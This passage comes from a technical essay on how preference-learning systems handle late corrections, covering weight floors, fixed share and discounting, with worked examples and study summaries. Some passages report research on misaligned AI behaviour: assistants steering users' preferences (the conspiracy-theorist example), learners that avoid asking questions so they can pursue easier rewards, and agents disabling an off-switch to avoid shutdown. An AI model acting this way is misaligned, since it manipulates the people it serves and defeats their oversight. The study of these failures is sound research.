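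## What does a late correction mean?

A machine still has to work out what a correction is evidence of, whatever makes it willing to stop. A person who objects after a long run of agreement may have changed their mind, but other explanations are possible, and each calls for a different update.

### A steak after a hundred vegetarian dinners

Suppose an assistant orders dinner for Tom. It has three hypotheses: he wants vegetarian food (A, starting weight 0.45), he wants meat (B, 0.45), or he wants whatever is cheapest (C, 0.1). On 100 evenings in a row Tom picks a vegetarian dish, which is also the cheapest on the menu, and B's weight collapses. Then he orders a steak. There are at least four explanations:

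- Tom's preferences have changed, and he is no longer a vegetarian.
- The assistant was wrong all along. Tom only wanted cheap food, and tonight his employer is paying.
- The human model misread his choices. Tom's vegetarian partner ate with him on all 100 evenings, and he picked dishes they could share.
- The order is a slip or an attack. Tom tapped the wrong line, or somebody else is using his account.

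| Explanation | The 100 earlier dinners | What the weights should do | What a floor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed preferences | Accurate then, out of date now | Move quickly to B | Speeds up the move |
| Wrong all along | Still valid, but C fits them as well as A does | Move to C | Very little, because C never collapsed |
| Misread choices | Almost worthless as evidence | Return to about where they started, then shift towards B | Too little, because B should be near 0.45 |
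| Slip or attack | Still valid | Hardly move | Makes the assistant react too strongly |

If Tom only wanted cheap food, plain updating already works well. C predicted the first 100 dinners as well as A did, so the ratio between their weights is still 1 to 4.5. Suppose someone who cares only about price orders steak half the time when another person pays, and a vegetarian does so 2% of the time. One steak then raises C to about 85%. If C isn't on the list of hypotheses, neither the steak nor a floor can add it.

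If Tom was choosing for his partner, the assistant can reinterpret the 100 dinners only if it stored his choices and who was at the table. It can't do this from its weights alone, because they are a sufficient record of him only if the human model is right.

Repetition helps to tell a change from a slip. Suppose Tom's diet has a 1 in 500 chance of changing before each dinner, and he orders meat by mistake 2% of the time while he is a vegetarian and 80% of the time after the change. If these are the only two explanations, one steak makes a change about 7% likely, two in a row 77%, and three 99%. But repetition can't rule out an intruder who keeps ordering steak, or a week of meals on expenses. To rule those out, the assistant has to know the circumstances or ask.

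Designers often build one explanation into the system. *SAGER* (2026) describes a recommender in which a language model keeps a written profile of each user. The prompt has the model favor reinforcing old preferences over weakening them, because "a single interaction rarely invalidates a long-term pattern". *AdaHome* (2026) describes a smart-home assistant with the opposite default, in which a past interaction loses about half its influence in seven days. If Tom ordered one dinner a day through such a system, a week of steaks would outweigh any number of earlier vegetarian dinners, whether he had changed his diet or was on a business trip.

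Some apparent corrections aren't corrections. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt a language model to its user, notes that a follow-up message may simply move the task forward. Its method relies on such cases averaging out over many messages. That is reasonable for learning someone's general taste, but it doesn't help interpret a single urgent objection.

### How well language models recognise a change

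*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often preferences really change. It followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and six preferences it might affect, then rated those preferences before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may reflect inconsistent use of the scale. Even so, an assistant would usually be wrong to assume that a major event had changed its user's preferences, though it would miss a change fairly often if it never assumed one.

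Li and colleagues then tested language models on six-month conversations with simulated users. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice without saying so. The model has to choose the reply that suits her now. All 25 models in the main test did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, though only by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they were wrong, they picked the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. The bias towards old preferences was consistent but small, and the models did poorly even when preferences had not changed.

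A follow-up on 200 questions tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Given only the relevant conversations, they scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models could find the evidence but failed to infer the change from it. Human annotators could usually infer it; in a sample of 60 questions, the majority picked the intended new preference 87% of the time.

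This doesn't look like the result of collapsed weights. A learner with collapsed weights recovers as evidence for the new preference builds up, but these models were no more accurate overall when the history expressed the new preference more often than the old one.

Language models can also make mistakes when the user states the change outright. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models successive values of the same variable, such as a meal preference that goes from gluten-free to Mediterranean, and asked for the current one. In one set of tests, the small model Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors, 331 of which were old values. Yet the model still represented the new value internally. When Qwen gave an outdated answer about a user's preferences, a simple classifier reading its final layer assigned the current value an average probability of 85%.

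Guo and colleagues traced the errors to attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier text a model uses. Several old values together can receive more attention than the current one. A minimum weight on the new preference wouldn't fix this, because the model already represents that preference strongly but fails to use it. Redirecting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors without retraining.

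### Learners that misread people

Older studies with simulated people show how a bad model of human behavior produces false confidence. In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit study, a simulated person repeatedly chooses among four options, each of which pays one point with its own unknown probability. The person sees the payoffs and gradually learns which option is best. A robot sees only the choices and has to infer the four probabilities from them. It can either model the person's learning correctly or assume that the person knew the best option from the start and sometimes chooses another by mistake.

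The table gives the log-density that the robot's belief assigns to the true probabilities after five choices. Before any choices it is 0, so a negative number means that watching the person made the belief worse. The last two columns show how much the person's total reward over 50 rounds changes when a robot helps by choosing for them.

| How the simulated person chooses | Log-density, learning modelled | Log-density, learning ignored | Change in reward, learning modelled | Change in reward, learning ignored |
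|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a win, switches after a loss | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising or little-tried options, with some noise | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans almost optimally | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

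For three of the five kinds of learner, a robot that ignored the person's learning ended up with a worse belief than if it had seen nothing. It also lowered the person's reward in four of the five cases.

Chan and colleagues also proved that the mistake can become permanent. Suppose one option has a known value and the other has an unknown but higher value. The person picks whatever has given the most reward so far, and the robot picks whatever the person has requested most often. If both pick the known option in the same round, they will keep picking it forever. The person never discovers anything that would lead them to object, so there is no correction for a floor to amplify.

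Giles and Chan found much the same over a longer run in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020). Their simulated person learned to move around a small grid, and the observer started with 25 equally likely reward hypotheses, giving the true one 4%. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that ignored the person's learning still gave the true hypothesis barely more than 4%. An observer that expected learning but had the details wrong usually did much better, often reaching 20% or more. The earliest demonstrations misled the first observer most, so discounting them would have helped, even though the person's preferences never changed.

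Ignoring other human biases does similar damage. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overoptimism. A robot that treated them as rational apart from random slips could do worse than one that kept its starting beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The robot concludes that they value the small reward almost as much as the large one. The robot often did far better when it knew the type of bias, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was.

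Real people may also change the standard behind their feedback. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined ratings that 50 people gave to game-playing agents as the agents learned. The same person often rated similar behaviour very differently. Ji and Chen think that people reward exploration early on and later expect results, although their plots can't fully separate this from noise. They therefore compare only behaviour that a person rated within the same five seconds, which keeps the old data but discards comparisons between distant moments. Tom's assistant could similarly use his past choices between dishes on the same menu and ignore whether his ratings rose or fell over the year.

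### How good does the human model have to be?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* shows that a tiny error in the human model can ruin the inferred reward, but its worst case is very contrived. The simulated person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. The paper also proves a more hopeful result for people whose behaviour responds smoothly to their preferences, which roughly means that someone who comes to like chocolate more must not become less likely to choose it. For such people, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the error in the human model, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, where c depends on how sharply the person's choices distinguish one reward from another.

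The paper tested this with data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell without sudden jumps as the human model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards one that copied the players. This is encouraging, but the test covered a single game with one unknown number to infer, and the theorem's condition fails even in some simple navigation problems.

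In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out what an observer can learn from a person if it assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, so that in the long run they do about as well as if they had always made the best choice. The observer can then find the best action by copying the person's latest choice, and its total shortfall exceeds the person's regret by at most 1. But no method can guarantee to recover how much the person values every option, because for any method there is a person of this kind for whom the average error never shrinks to zero.

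That gap matters because deference depends on how the possible loss compares with the possible gain. Someone can know Tom's favourite dish without knowing how much he would mind a steak. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do obtain a guarantee for the full reward if the person follows the Boltzmann model and the person's estimates converge on the truth. The observer then needs to know that the person chooses this way.

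A floor can't substitute for a reasonable human model. The floor sets the lowest weight B can start from, but the human model determines whether each new choice raises or lowers that weight. If the model counts Tom's objections as evidence for A, B will stay at the floor however often he objects.

Partial misreading is almost as bad. Suppose Tom prefers meat but picks vegetarian dishes 80% of the time for his partner's sake. The assistant treats every choice as his own preference and assumes, as in the earlier two-hypothesis example, that he chooses what he prefers 80% of the time. A floor raises B's probability to 0.01 whenever it falls lower. B overtakes A only once meat orders since B was last at the floor outnumber vegetarian ones by four. In the long run, B is ahead after only about one dinner in 250, and the next few vegetarian dinners push it back down. A model that gave no weight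 to shared dinners would learn Tom's preference from the few he eats alone.

### When the learner causes the change

So far, Tom's preferences have changed for reasons of his own, but an assistant that talks to him every day may also change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks for fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start. A learner that tracks her current wishes perfectly would detect no error to correct.

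Carroll and colleagues illustrate the incentive with Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He rates the first showing at −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later showing at +100. If the system scores each moment by Bob's view at the time, the second showing cancels the loss from the first, and the third brings the total to +100. A system that plans over at least three steps therefore has an incentive to convert him. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to this objective.

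Other objectives have other faults:

- Scoring everything by Bob's initial wishes protects him here, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one.
- Planning only one step ahead removes the incentive for slow persuasion but still rewards clickbait.
- Allowing only influence that every possible version of Bob would prefer to inaction may leave the system with nothing to do.

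Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious.

A floor can strengthen the learner's incentive to steer the person, though it doesn't create that incentive. If the learner can cause changes of mind and scores future outcomes by the weights it will have then, a floor lets it benefit much sooner from steering the person, because the weights recover quickly.

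In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied how a machine can manipulate its own learning. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and follows the advice. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1, because success in banking is easier. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it will ask its mother, even if asking her loses it a point whichever career is right, since 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the learner's actions can change what it expects to conclude.

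They tested the idea with simulated agents on a small grid. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to avoid asking either of them. It stayed evenly split between the two careers and went for the banker's money. Its expected reward was 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 by the true reward. Going straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9. Tom's assistant could have a similar reason not to ask about dinner if it finds steak easier to supply and expects him to say no.

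Some floors make learning riggable in this technical sense. Suppose B is at a floor of 0.01, and the machine can ask Tom an either-or question that he answers correctly 80% of the time. By the machine's own estimate, his answer will probably lower B's weight to 0.0025 but may raise it to 0.039, so the expected weight is still 0.01. A floor enforced by projection lifts the 0.0025 back to 0.01, which raises the expected weight to 0.016. The machine can therefore expect to increase B's weight just by asking questions, which benefits it if B is the easier preference to satisfy. Fixed share avoids this if it redistributes weight on a fixed schedule, whether or not the machine asks anything, because the expected weight is then the same either way.

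Armstrong and colleagues propose a more general remedy, in which the machine pursues the reward that people would have stated if nobody had switched the machine on. Nothing it does can change what they would have stated, so it gains nothing by manipulating what they say. But this also excludes good influence. If the assistant introduces Tom to a cuisine that he comes to love, his new taste doesn't count, because he wouldn't have acquired it without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues make the same objection to objectives based on how people would have developed without the AI.

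The remedy is also hard to combine with late corrections. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance.

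## Does a small weight change what the learner does?

A learner can keep some weight on a rival reward hypothesis and still act as if that weight were zero. Reward learners usually choose the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over their hypotheses by weight. A rival at a minimum weight of 0.01 gets one hundredth of the weight in that average, which is often too little to change the choice.

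### Shredding or storing

Suppose a household robot finds a stack of old papers. It can shred them or store them in the attic. Under hypothesis A, the owner wants the space, and under hypothesis B, the owner wants to keep the papers.

| Action | Score under A | Score under B | Expected score with B at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shred | 10 | −50 | 9.4 |
| Box | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The robot shreds the papers. It would also shred them if B's weight were 10^−36, so a floor that raised this weight by 34 orders of magnitude would not change its choice.

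Shredding gains 2 points over boxing if A is true and loses 58 if B is true, which is 29 times as much. At a floor of 0.01, that ratio has to exceed 99 to change the choice, as with the frozen weights earlier, and at the ten-expert floor of 0.0004 it has to exceed 2,499. (The floor needed for deference follows the same logic, with the person's error rate added.)

These thresholds assume that A and B use the same scale. If we multiply every score under B by 100, the same actions still score best under B, but B influences the robot as much as if its odds were 100 times higher. A designer who sets a floor without fixing a common scale therefore hasn't decided how much influence the rival hypothesis will have.

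A small weight matters much more once new evidence arrives. The robot switches to boxing when B's weight passes 3.3%. A floor of 1% is below that threshold, so it leaves the robot's default unchanged, but a single objection like the one in the earlier two-hypothesis example raises B to 3.9%, which is enough for the robot to box the papers. Without a floor, if B has fallen to 10^−36 after a hundred answers, the robot needs 58 objections in a row before it switches.

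### Asking first and keeping options open

A small weight can also make asking worthwhile. If the owner always answers correctly, the robot can shred the papers under A and box them under B, for an expected score of 9.98. Shredding without asking scores 9.4, so the robot should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 0.58 points. If B's weight were one in a million, asking would raise the expected score by only about 0.00006 points, and the robot would almost never ask.

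*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds an assistant that makes this comparison. A language model proposes several questions, and the assistant estimates how well it could act after hearing the answer to the best one, minus a penalty for asking. It compares this with an estimate for acting at once, which accounts for the possibility that the user rejects and corrects the action, after which the assistant can still do something useful.

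That allowance disappears when an action is irreversible, so a small weight matters most before such an action. Suppose the robot puts the papers in a recycling bin instead of shredding them, and the owner can take them out at a loss of 1 point. The owner's answer is then worth only 0.01 points, so the robot might as well act and see whether the owner objects.

If the robot can't ask the owner until tomorrow, it can box the papers today and shred them later if A turns out to be true. By the same arithmetic, waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses less than 0.58 points. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses a general version, an assistance game in which the agent acts for a while before it learns the true reward. The best policy balances average reward now against the agent's average ability to achieve whatever reward turns out to be true. The more likely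 the agent is to learn the true reward at each step, the more weight it should give to that ability.

Waiting for certainty isn't practical, though. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) points out that nobody wants a household robot that must learn how they like their walls painted before it will bake a cake. In all these calculations, an option that only B values counts in proportion to B's weight, so a learner that gives B almost no weight has almost no reason to preserve that option.

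### Preserving options without weights

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method that preserves options whatever the agent believes. They call it attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent one primary reward R and a set of auxiliary rewards, which need not include the correct reward or anything a person wants. For each auxiliary reward i, the agent estimates how much of it could still be obtained after taking an action (Q_i(action)) and after doing nothing (Q_i(nothing)). It then maximises

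R(action) − λ × [ sum of |Q_i(action) − Q_i(nothing)| ] / [ sum of Q_i(nothing) ]

Every auxiliary reward counts equally, and no evidence about the person changes that, so no weight can collapse. The number λ sets the penalty's strength. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's suspicion that the primary reward is wrong.

Suppose shredding has a primary reward of 1 and boxing has 0.8. If the robot does nothing, it could achieve 5, 5 and 10 on three auxiliary rewards. Shredding would change these to 5, 1 and 4, and boxing would change them to 5, 4.5 and 9.5. With λ = 0.67, shredding scores 0.67 and boxing scores 0.77. The robot therefore boxes the papers, even though it has no hypothesis about whether the owner wants them.

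Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary rewards. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, where it could not be moved again, and bumped into a person on the way to its goal. Their agent reached the goal without doing either. As few as five random rewards were enough, which suggests that the same kinds of damage interfere with very different goals.

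In another test, the agent had two steps to disable an off-switch before being shut down. The penalty covers increases in ability as well as decreases, and an agent that avoids shutdown can achieve far more than one that is off, so disabling the switch carries a large penalty. With the full method, the agent left the switch alone. It disabled the switch with a version that penalised only decreases. It also did so with a version that learned by trial and error and compared outcomes only one step ahead, because most of the effect of disabling the switch came later.

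*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) revisits the method and notes that a penalty on increases also discourages an agent from manipulating particular capabilities. But a strong penalty can stop useful work. When λ was above 1, the agent in the grid worlds never finished its task. The method also teaches the agent nothing about what the owner wants, so it can protect the papers until a correction comes, but it can't help the robot learn from the correction.

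### A preference learner with an explicit floor

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a working system that does have a floor. The system summarises product reviews for individual shoppers. It sorts review sentences into K themes, or "aspects", such as fragrance or packaging, and gives each aspect a weight that estimates how much the shopper cares about it. These weights aren't probabilities that a hypothesis is true, but they sum to 1 and the system updates them in the same way as exponential weights.

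Each round has four steps:

1. The system selects review sentences that match its current weights, and a language model rewrites them as a summary.
2. The shopper rates the summary from 0 to 1. The system subtracts a running average of past ratings to get a centred rating f.
3. The system multiplies the weight of each aspect k by exp(η × f × z_k), where η is the learning rate and z_k is that aspect's share of the selected sentences. It then rescales the weights.
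4. It uses the projection described earlier to keep the weights inside a "truncated simplex", in which every weight is at least the floor δ.

Roy and colleagues proved that over T rounds

regret ≤ [ ln(1/δ) + (1 + ln(1/δ))(1 − Kδ)V ] / η_T + (c²/2)(η_1 + … + η_T) + 2cKδT

Here V is the total change in the shopper's true preferences, c is the largest possible size of a centred rating, and η_T is the learning rate in the last round. The comparison is with the shopper's true preferences in each round.

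Lowering the floor δ raises ln(1/δ) in the bound but reduces the linear term, 2cKδT. The logarithm rises because the weight on a neglected aspect has further to rise when the shopper starts to care about it. The linear term falls because the system has to give less weight to aspects the shopper doesn't care about. With ten aspects, c = 1 and 100 rounds, lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the linear term from 20 to 2 and raises ln(1/δ) from 4.6 to 6.9. If the designer knows the number of rounds in advance, setting δ = 1/[K(T + 1)] keeps the linear term below 2c. The linear term disappears if the shopper's true preferences never fall below the floor.

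The theorem covers regret only on the sentences the system selected. Roy and colleagues state that it doesn't show that the system finds the shopper's true preferences, or how well it would have done with other sentences. Their drift experiment shows why this limit matters.

The experiment used Amazon reviews of beauty products and a simulated shopper whose main interest gradually moved from one aspect (number 6) to another (number 5). The top-scoring version of the system always picked the sentences with the highest scores, after a penalty for repetition. The randomised version added noise to the scores, so it sometimes picked sentences that seemed less relevant. Both versions had the minimum weight, and both lagged behind the change in interest. The randomised version then moved its weight to the new aspect, while the top-scoring version recovered less well, especially in the sentences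 it selected.

The update rule may explain this. If the selected sentences contain almost nothing about aspect 5, z_5 is close to zero. A low rating reduces the weight of aspect 6, but rescaling raises all the unseen aspects by about the same factor, so the new weights don't show which of them the shopper now wants. The system also compares each rating with a running average, so steadily low ratings soon count as normal. The floor keeps some weight on aspect 5 but doesn't make the system show it to the shopper.

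Other results in the paper make the benefit of randomness look less general. The drift test used ten aspects. In a separate test of how much each version gained from learning, the randomised version did far better than the top-scoring version with five or ten aspects, slightly worse with 15, and nearly the same with 20 or 25. When preferences were stable, selecting sentences almost without randomness worked slightly better than the standard setting.

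The experiments also don't measure how much the floor helped. The appendix varies the selection method, the weighting of sentences, the number of aspects and how sharply the system assigns sentences to aspects, but never the floor alone, and it doesn't give the value of δ. In a comparison with other learning methods, the average rating near the end was 0.701 for the system with the floor and 0.696 for Thompson sampling, which keeps a Bayesian belief about the shopper's preferences and acts on a random draw from it. That difference is well within the variation between users.

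In a study with 61 participants, people chose the personalised summary over a generic one in 69.9% of comparisons. But the study tested the quality of the summaries, not the system's ability to follow a change.

### When nobody complains

A learner that is too confident to ask may never get the evidence it needs. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) proves a stark version of this for an agent that asks questions only when it is unsure and never learns from complaints about its actions.

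Suppose a person's preference switches once, at a random point in T rounds, and the agent sees nothing that shows when. At round t, the old action is wrong with probability t/T and the new one with probability 1 − t/T. The agent does best by changing its action halfway through, but it still makes about T/4 mistakes on average, or 25 in 100 rounds and 250 in 1,000. If a complaint after its first mistake teaches it the right action, it makes at most one mistake per switch, however long the run. The proof assumes that the complaint identifies the right action, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be confused or wrong.

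A floor kept by projection would not help the silent agent, because B would stay at 0.01 until some evidence arrived. But under fixed share with two hypotheses and α = 0.02, B's weight would rise from 0.01 to 0.10 after ten rounds without evidence and to 0.32 after 50. The agent would become unsure again and start asking questions, which the proof rules out by assumption. (This works only if the agent doesn't treat silence as approval.)

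Liang and colleagues tested the idea with language-model agents that stored written notes about simulated users. In one set of tasks, a household robot fetched and put away objects for 40 users, and in the other, an agent shopped for 20. After the agents had learned each user's preferences, the researchers changed those preferences, let the agents interact with the users again, and tested the agents on new tasks without feedback.

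| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from complaints | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Once it had a note that a user's favourite drink was herbal tea, it didn't ask again, and it kept bringing tea after the user switched to coffee. The failure was much milder in the shopping tasks. There the agent still did worse than the agents that learned from complaints, but far better than the one with no memory.

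These agents had no numerical weights and no floor. They recovered because the simulated users told them what was wrong, often explicitly ("now I prefer coffee"). One such sentence is far stronger evidence than a choice that is right 80% of the time, so even a learner with a very small weight on the new preference could recover quickly after hearing it.

### Preferences redrawn at round 250

*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) studied weaker feedback, in which the agent learns only whether its choice was right. The agent was a personal assistant that had to pick one of six tools, such as an app for ordering coffee, for each request. Each of 50 simulated users had hidden preferences among the tools, and the researchers redrew every user's preferences at round 250 of 500.

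They compared two ways of choosing a tool. A frequency method picks the tool with the highest success rate so far. A bandit method, designed for problems in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, adds a bonus for tools it has tried less often. When a frequently used tool starts to fail, its estimated value drops and the bonus lets less familiar tools overtake it. Each method also had a version in which a language model checked whether the user had named a tool.

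| Method | Final accuracy, stable preferences | Final accuracy, redrawn preferences | Extra mistakes caused by the redraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 33.5% | 17.9% | 47.6 |
| Frequency with language model | 42.2% | 29.6% | 42.3 |
| Bandit | 37.6% | 34.6% | 49.4 |
| Bandit with language model | 45.6% | 41.6% | 41.7 |

By the end, the bandit methods had recovered most of their accuracy, but the frequency methods had not. None of the methods had a floor, and Gan and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. But the redraw caused about as many extra mistakes with exploration as without it (last column, calculated from their totals). Trying unfamiliar tools also leads to mistakes, and 250 rounds may have been too few for the benefit to show in the total.

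A floor alone would do little for the frequency method. Suppose the old favourite succeeded in 20 of 25 tries, while the tool the user now wants failed the only time the assistant tried it. Even if the old favourite then failed 25 times in a row, its success rate would still be 40%. Raising the other tool's rate from 0% to a floor of 1% would still leave the old favourite with the highest rate, so the assistant would keep choosing it.

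### A floor needs evidence to work on

None of these three experiments isolates the effect of a floor, because both versions of the review system had one and the agents in the other two studies had none. The experiments do show that learners without a floor can recover from a change if they explore or receive informative complaints, and that a floor doesn't guarantee a good recovery if the learner rarely sees evidence about the alternative.

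To separate the effects in the two-hypothesis example, suppose the person's wishes reverse after 100 answers, as before, but only some later rounds give the learner any evidence about B.

| Rounds that give evidence about B | Rounds to draw level, plain updating | Rounds to draw level, projected floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 100 | about 6 |
| One in ten | about 1,000 | about 55 |
| None | never | never |

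The floor reduces how much evidence the learner needs, while exploration and feedback determine how quickly it gets that evidence. To measure both effects, an experiment would have to run the same learner with and without a floor, and with and without exploration. It would also need feedback weak enough that a single complaint isn't conclusive.

Exploration and later complaints work for coffee apps and review summaries, where a mistake does little harm. They don't work for the owner's papers, because the robot would shred them before learning that it should have kept them. Before an irreversible act, the robot has to get its evidence by asking or waiting. If it maximises expected reward, it will do so only when B has enough weight to make the answer worth asking or waiting for.

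## How large should the floor be, and would another method do better?

The size of the floor determines how quickly the learner responds to evidence about B. With a high floor, the learner can follow a real change of mind within a few answers, but it may also mistake a few slips for one.

### Comparing floors

In the two-hypothesis example, each answer is 80% reliable and moves the log-odds of A by 1.386. A projected floor of 0.01 on B caps these log-odds at 4.595, so they follow a random walk with a ceiling.

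Suppose the person's wishes reverse while the log-odds are at the ceiling. Three steps down lower them by 4.159, which leaves A just ahead, so B needs a fourth. The first step takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 answers on average, because at the ceiling an answer for A changes nothing. Lower down, an answer for A undoes a step. Each later step therefore takes 1.25 answers plus a quarter of the time the previous step took, which gives 1.56, 1.64 and 1.66. The four add up to 6.1 answers. (The earlier figure of 5.5 treated the fall as smooth.)

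The same walk shows how often slips alone put B ahead when the person's wishes never change. In that case wrong answers are a quarter as common as right ones, so in the long run each position is a quarter as likely as the one above it. B leads when the walk is at least four steps below the ceiling, which happens (1/4)^4, or about 0.4%, of the time.

The table shows the trade-off. Its last two columns estimate how many of 1,000 answers leave the wrong hypothesis ahead, counting both slow recoveries and slips.

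| Floor | Steps B needs | Answers to recover | Wrong hypothesis ahead, stable wishes | Total, one reversal | Total, ten reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.8 | 6% | 65 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.4% | 10 | 65 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 7.8 | 0.1% | 9 | 79 |
| 0.0001 | 7 | 11.1 | 0.006% | 11 | 111 |

Lowering the floor tenfold lengthens recovery by about three answers on average and makes false reversals roughly ten times rarer. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose a fairly low floor. With one reversal, floors from 0.01 to 0.0001 work about equally well, while 0.1 is far worse.

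This depends on the answers being informative. If only 60% of them agree with the true hypothesis, recovering from a floor of 0.01 takes about 50 answers, and lowering the floor tenfold adds about 30 more. The table also gives all errors equal weight. Before an irreversible act, the stakes may justify a higher floor than the one that gives the best predictions.

### Setting the sharing rate

For fixed share, the best sharing rate is roughly the number of switches divided by the number of rounds. In the earlier example, with ten experts, 1,000 rounds and four switches, that rate is 0.004, which gives each expert a floor of 0.0004. For the projected update, Lu and Zhang set the floor at the number of stretches between switches divided by the product of the number of rounds and the number of experts, which here is 5/10,000 = 0.0005.

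Guessing the rate too high is worse than guessing it too low. In this example, the bound on extra logarithmic loss is 37.6 nats at the best rate, 43.2 at a tenth of that rate, and 65.0 at ten times that rate. A rate that is too low slows each of the four recoveries, while one that is too high takes weight from the leader in each of the other 995 rounds.

As Koolen and de Rooij point out, nobody can know the best rate before seeing the data. One remedy is to run several copies of fixed share with different rates and weight the copies by how well they predict. With ten copies, whose rates double from 0.001 to about 0.5, the combined loss is at most ln 10 = 2.3 nats more than the best copy's. In the four-switch example, using the nearest of these rates instead of the best possible rate adds at most about 0.3 nats more. The combined weight on each hypothesis is an average over the copies, so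 it never falls below 0.0001, the floor for the copy with the lowest rate.

Another remedy is to combine learners that started at different times, since earlier data doesn't influence a learner that started after the change. Markovich and Puchkin (2024), in *Score-based Change Point Detection via Tracking the Best of Infinitely Many Experts*, describe methods that add learners to a growing pool and weight them by performance. Running the pool can take a lot of computation. Lu and Zhang note that one method of this general kind keeps a virtual expert for every pairing of an expert with a round, which makes 10,000 in this example. Their own method avoids the pool and automatically halves the learning rate whenever the losses have varied too much for the current rate, but it still requires the number of switches as an input.

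### Discounting old evidence

A floor is only one way to stop old evidence from dominating. The main alternatives fail in different circumstances:

| Method | What weakens an outdated favourite | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Rivals keep a minimum weight | A run of slips can look like a change |
| Discounting | Evidence counts for less as it ages | The learner also forgets what is still true |
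| Restarting | The learner resets its weights after a detected change | The test can miss changes or raise false alarms |
| Memory of past leaders | Former favourites get more weight back | A hypothesis that has never led recovers slowly |

Each round, a discounting learner multiplies its past evidence by γ, a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9 and answers that are 80% reliable, the log-odds of A settle around 0.832/0.1 = 8.3, however long the history. After a reversal, they return to zero in about seven answers. If wishes are stable, the wrong hypothesis leads roughly 0.2% of the time, so the method does about as well as a floor between 0.01 and 0.001. Discounting also creates a floor, because the evidence can never add up to more than 1.386/0.1 = 13.9, which keeps B's weight above about one in a million.

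The two methods differ more when each answer is less informative, because a discount sets how many answers the learner remembers, while a floor sets how much evidence it needs before it switches hypotheses. With answers that are 60% reliable, the same discount leaves the wrong hypothesis ahead about 19% of the time. A floor of 0.01 keeps this below 1%, but recovery takes about 50 answers.

### Preference optimisation when preferences drift

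Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on comparisons that people made over months or years. One common method is to train a reward model on the comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and makes the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that both methods assume preferences stay stable.

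In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) added a discount to DPO by multiplying the training loss on each comparison by γ raised to a power that grows with the comparison's age. They tested it on Llama-2-7b-chat, with data spread over 100 time steps, and measured how often the trained model ranked pairs of responses in line with the latest preferences.

- **Gradual change of opinion.** The preferences moved from survey answers in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method scored above 60%, and methods without a discount about 55%.
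- **Sudden change.** The labels switched from one automatic scorer to another partway through. When most labels reversed and the switch came late, the discounted method led by as much as 20 percentage points.
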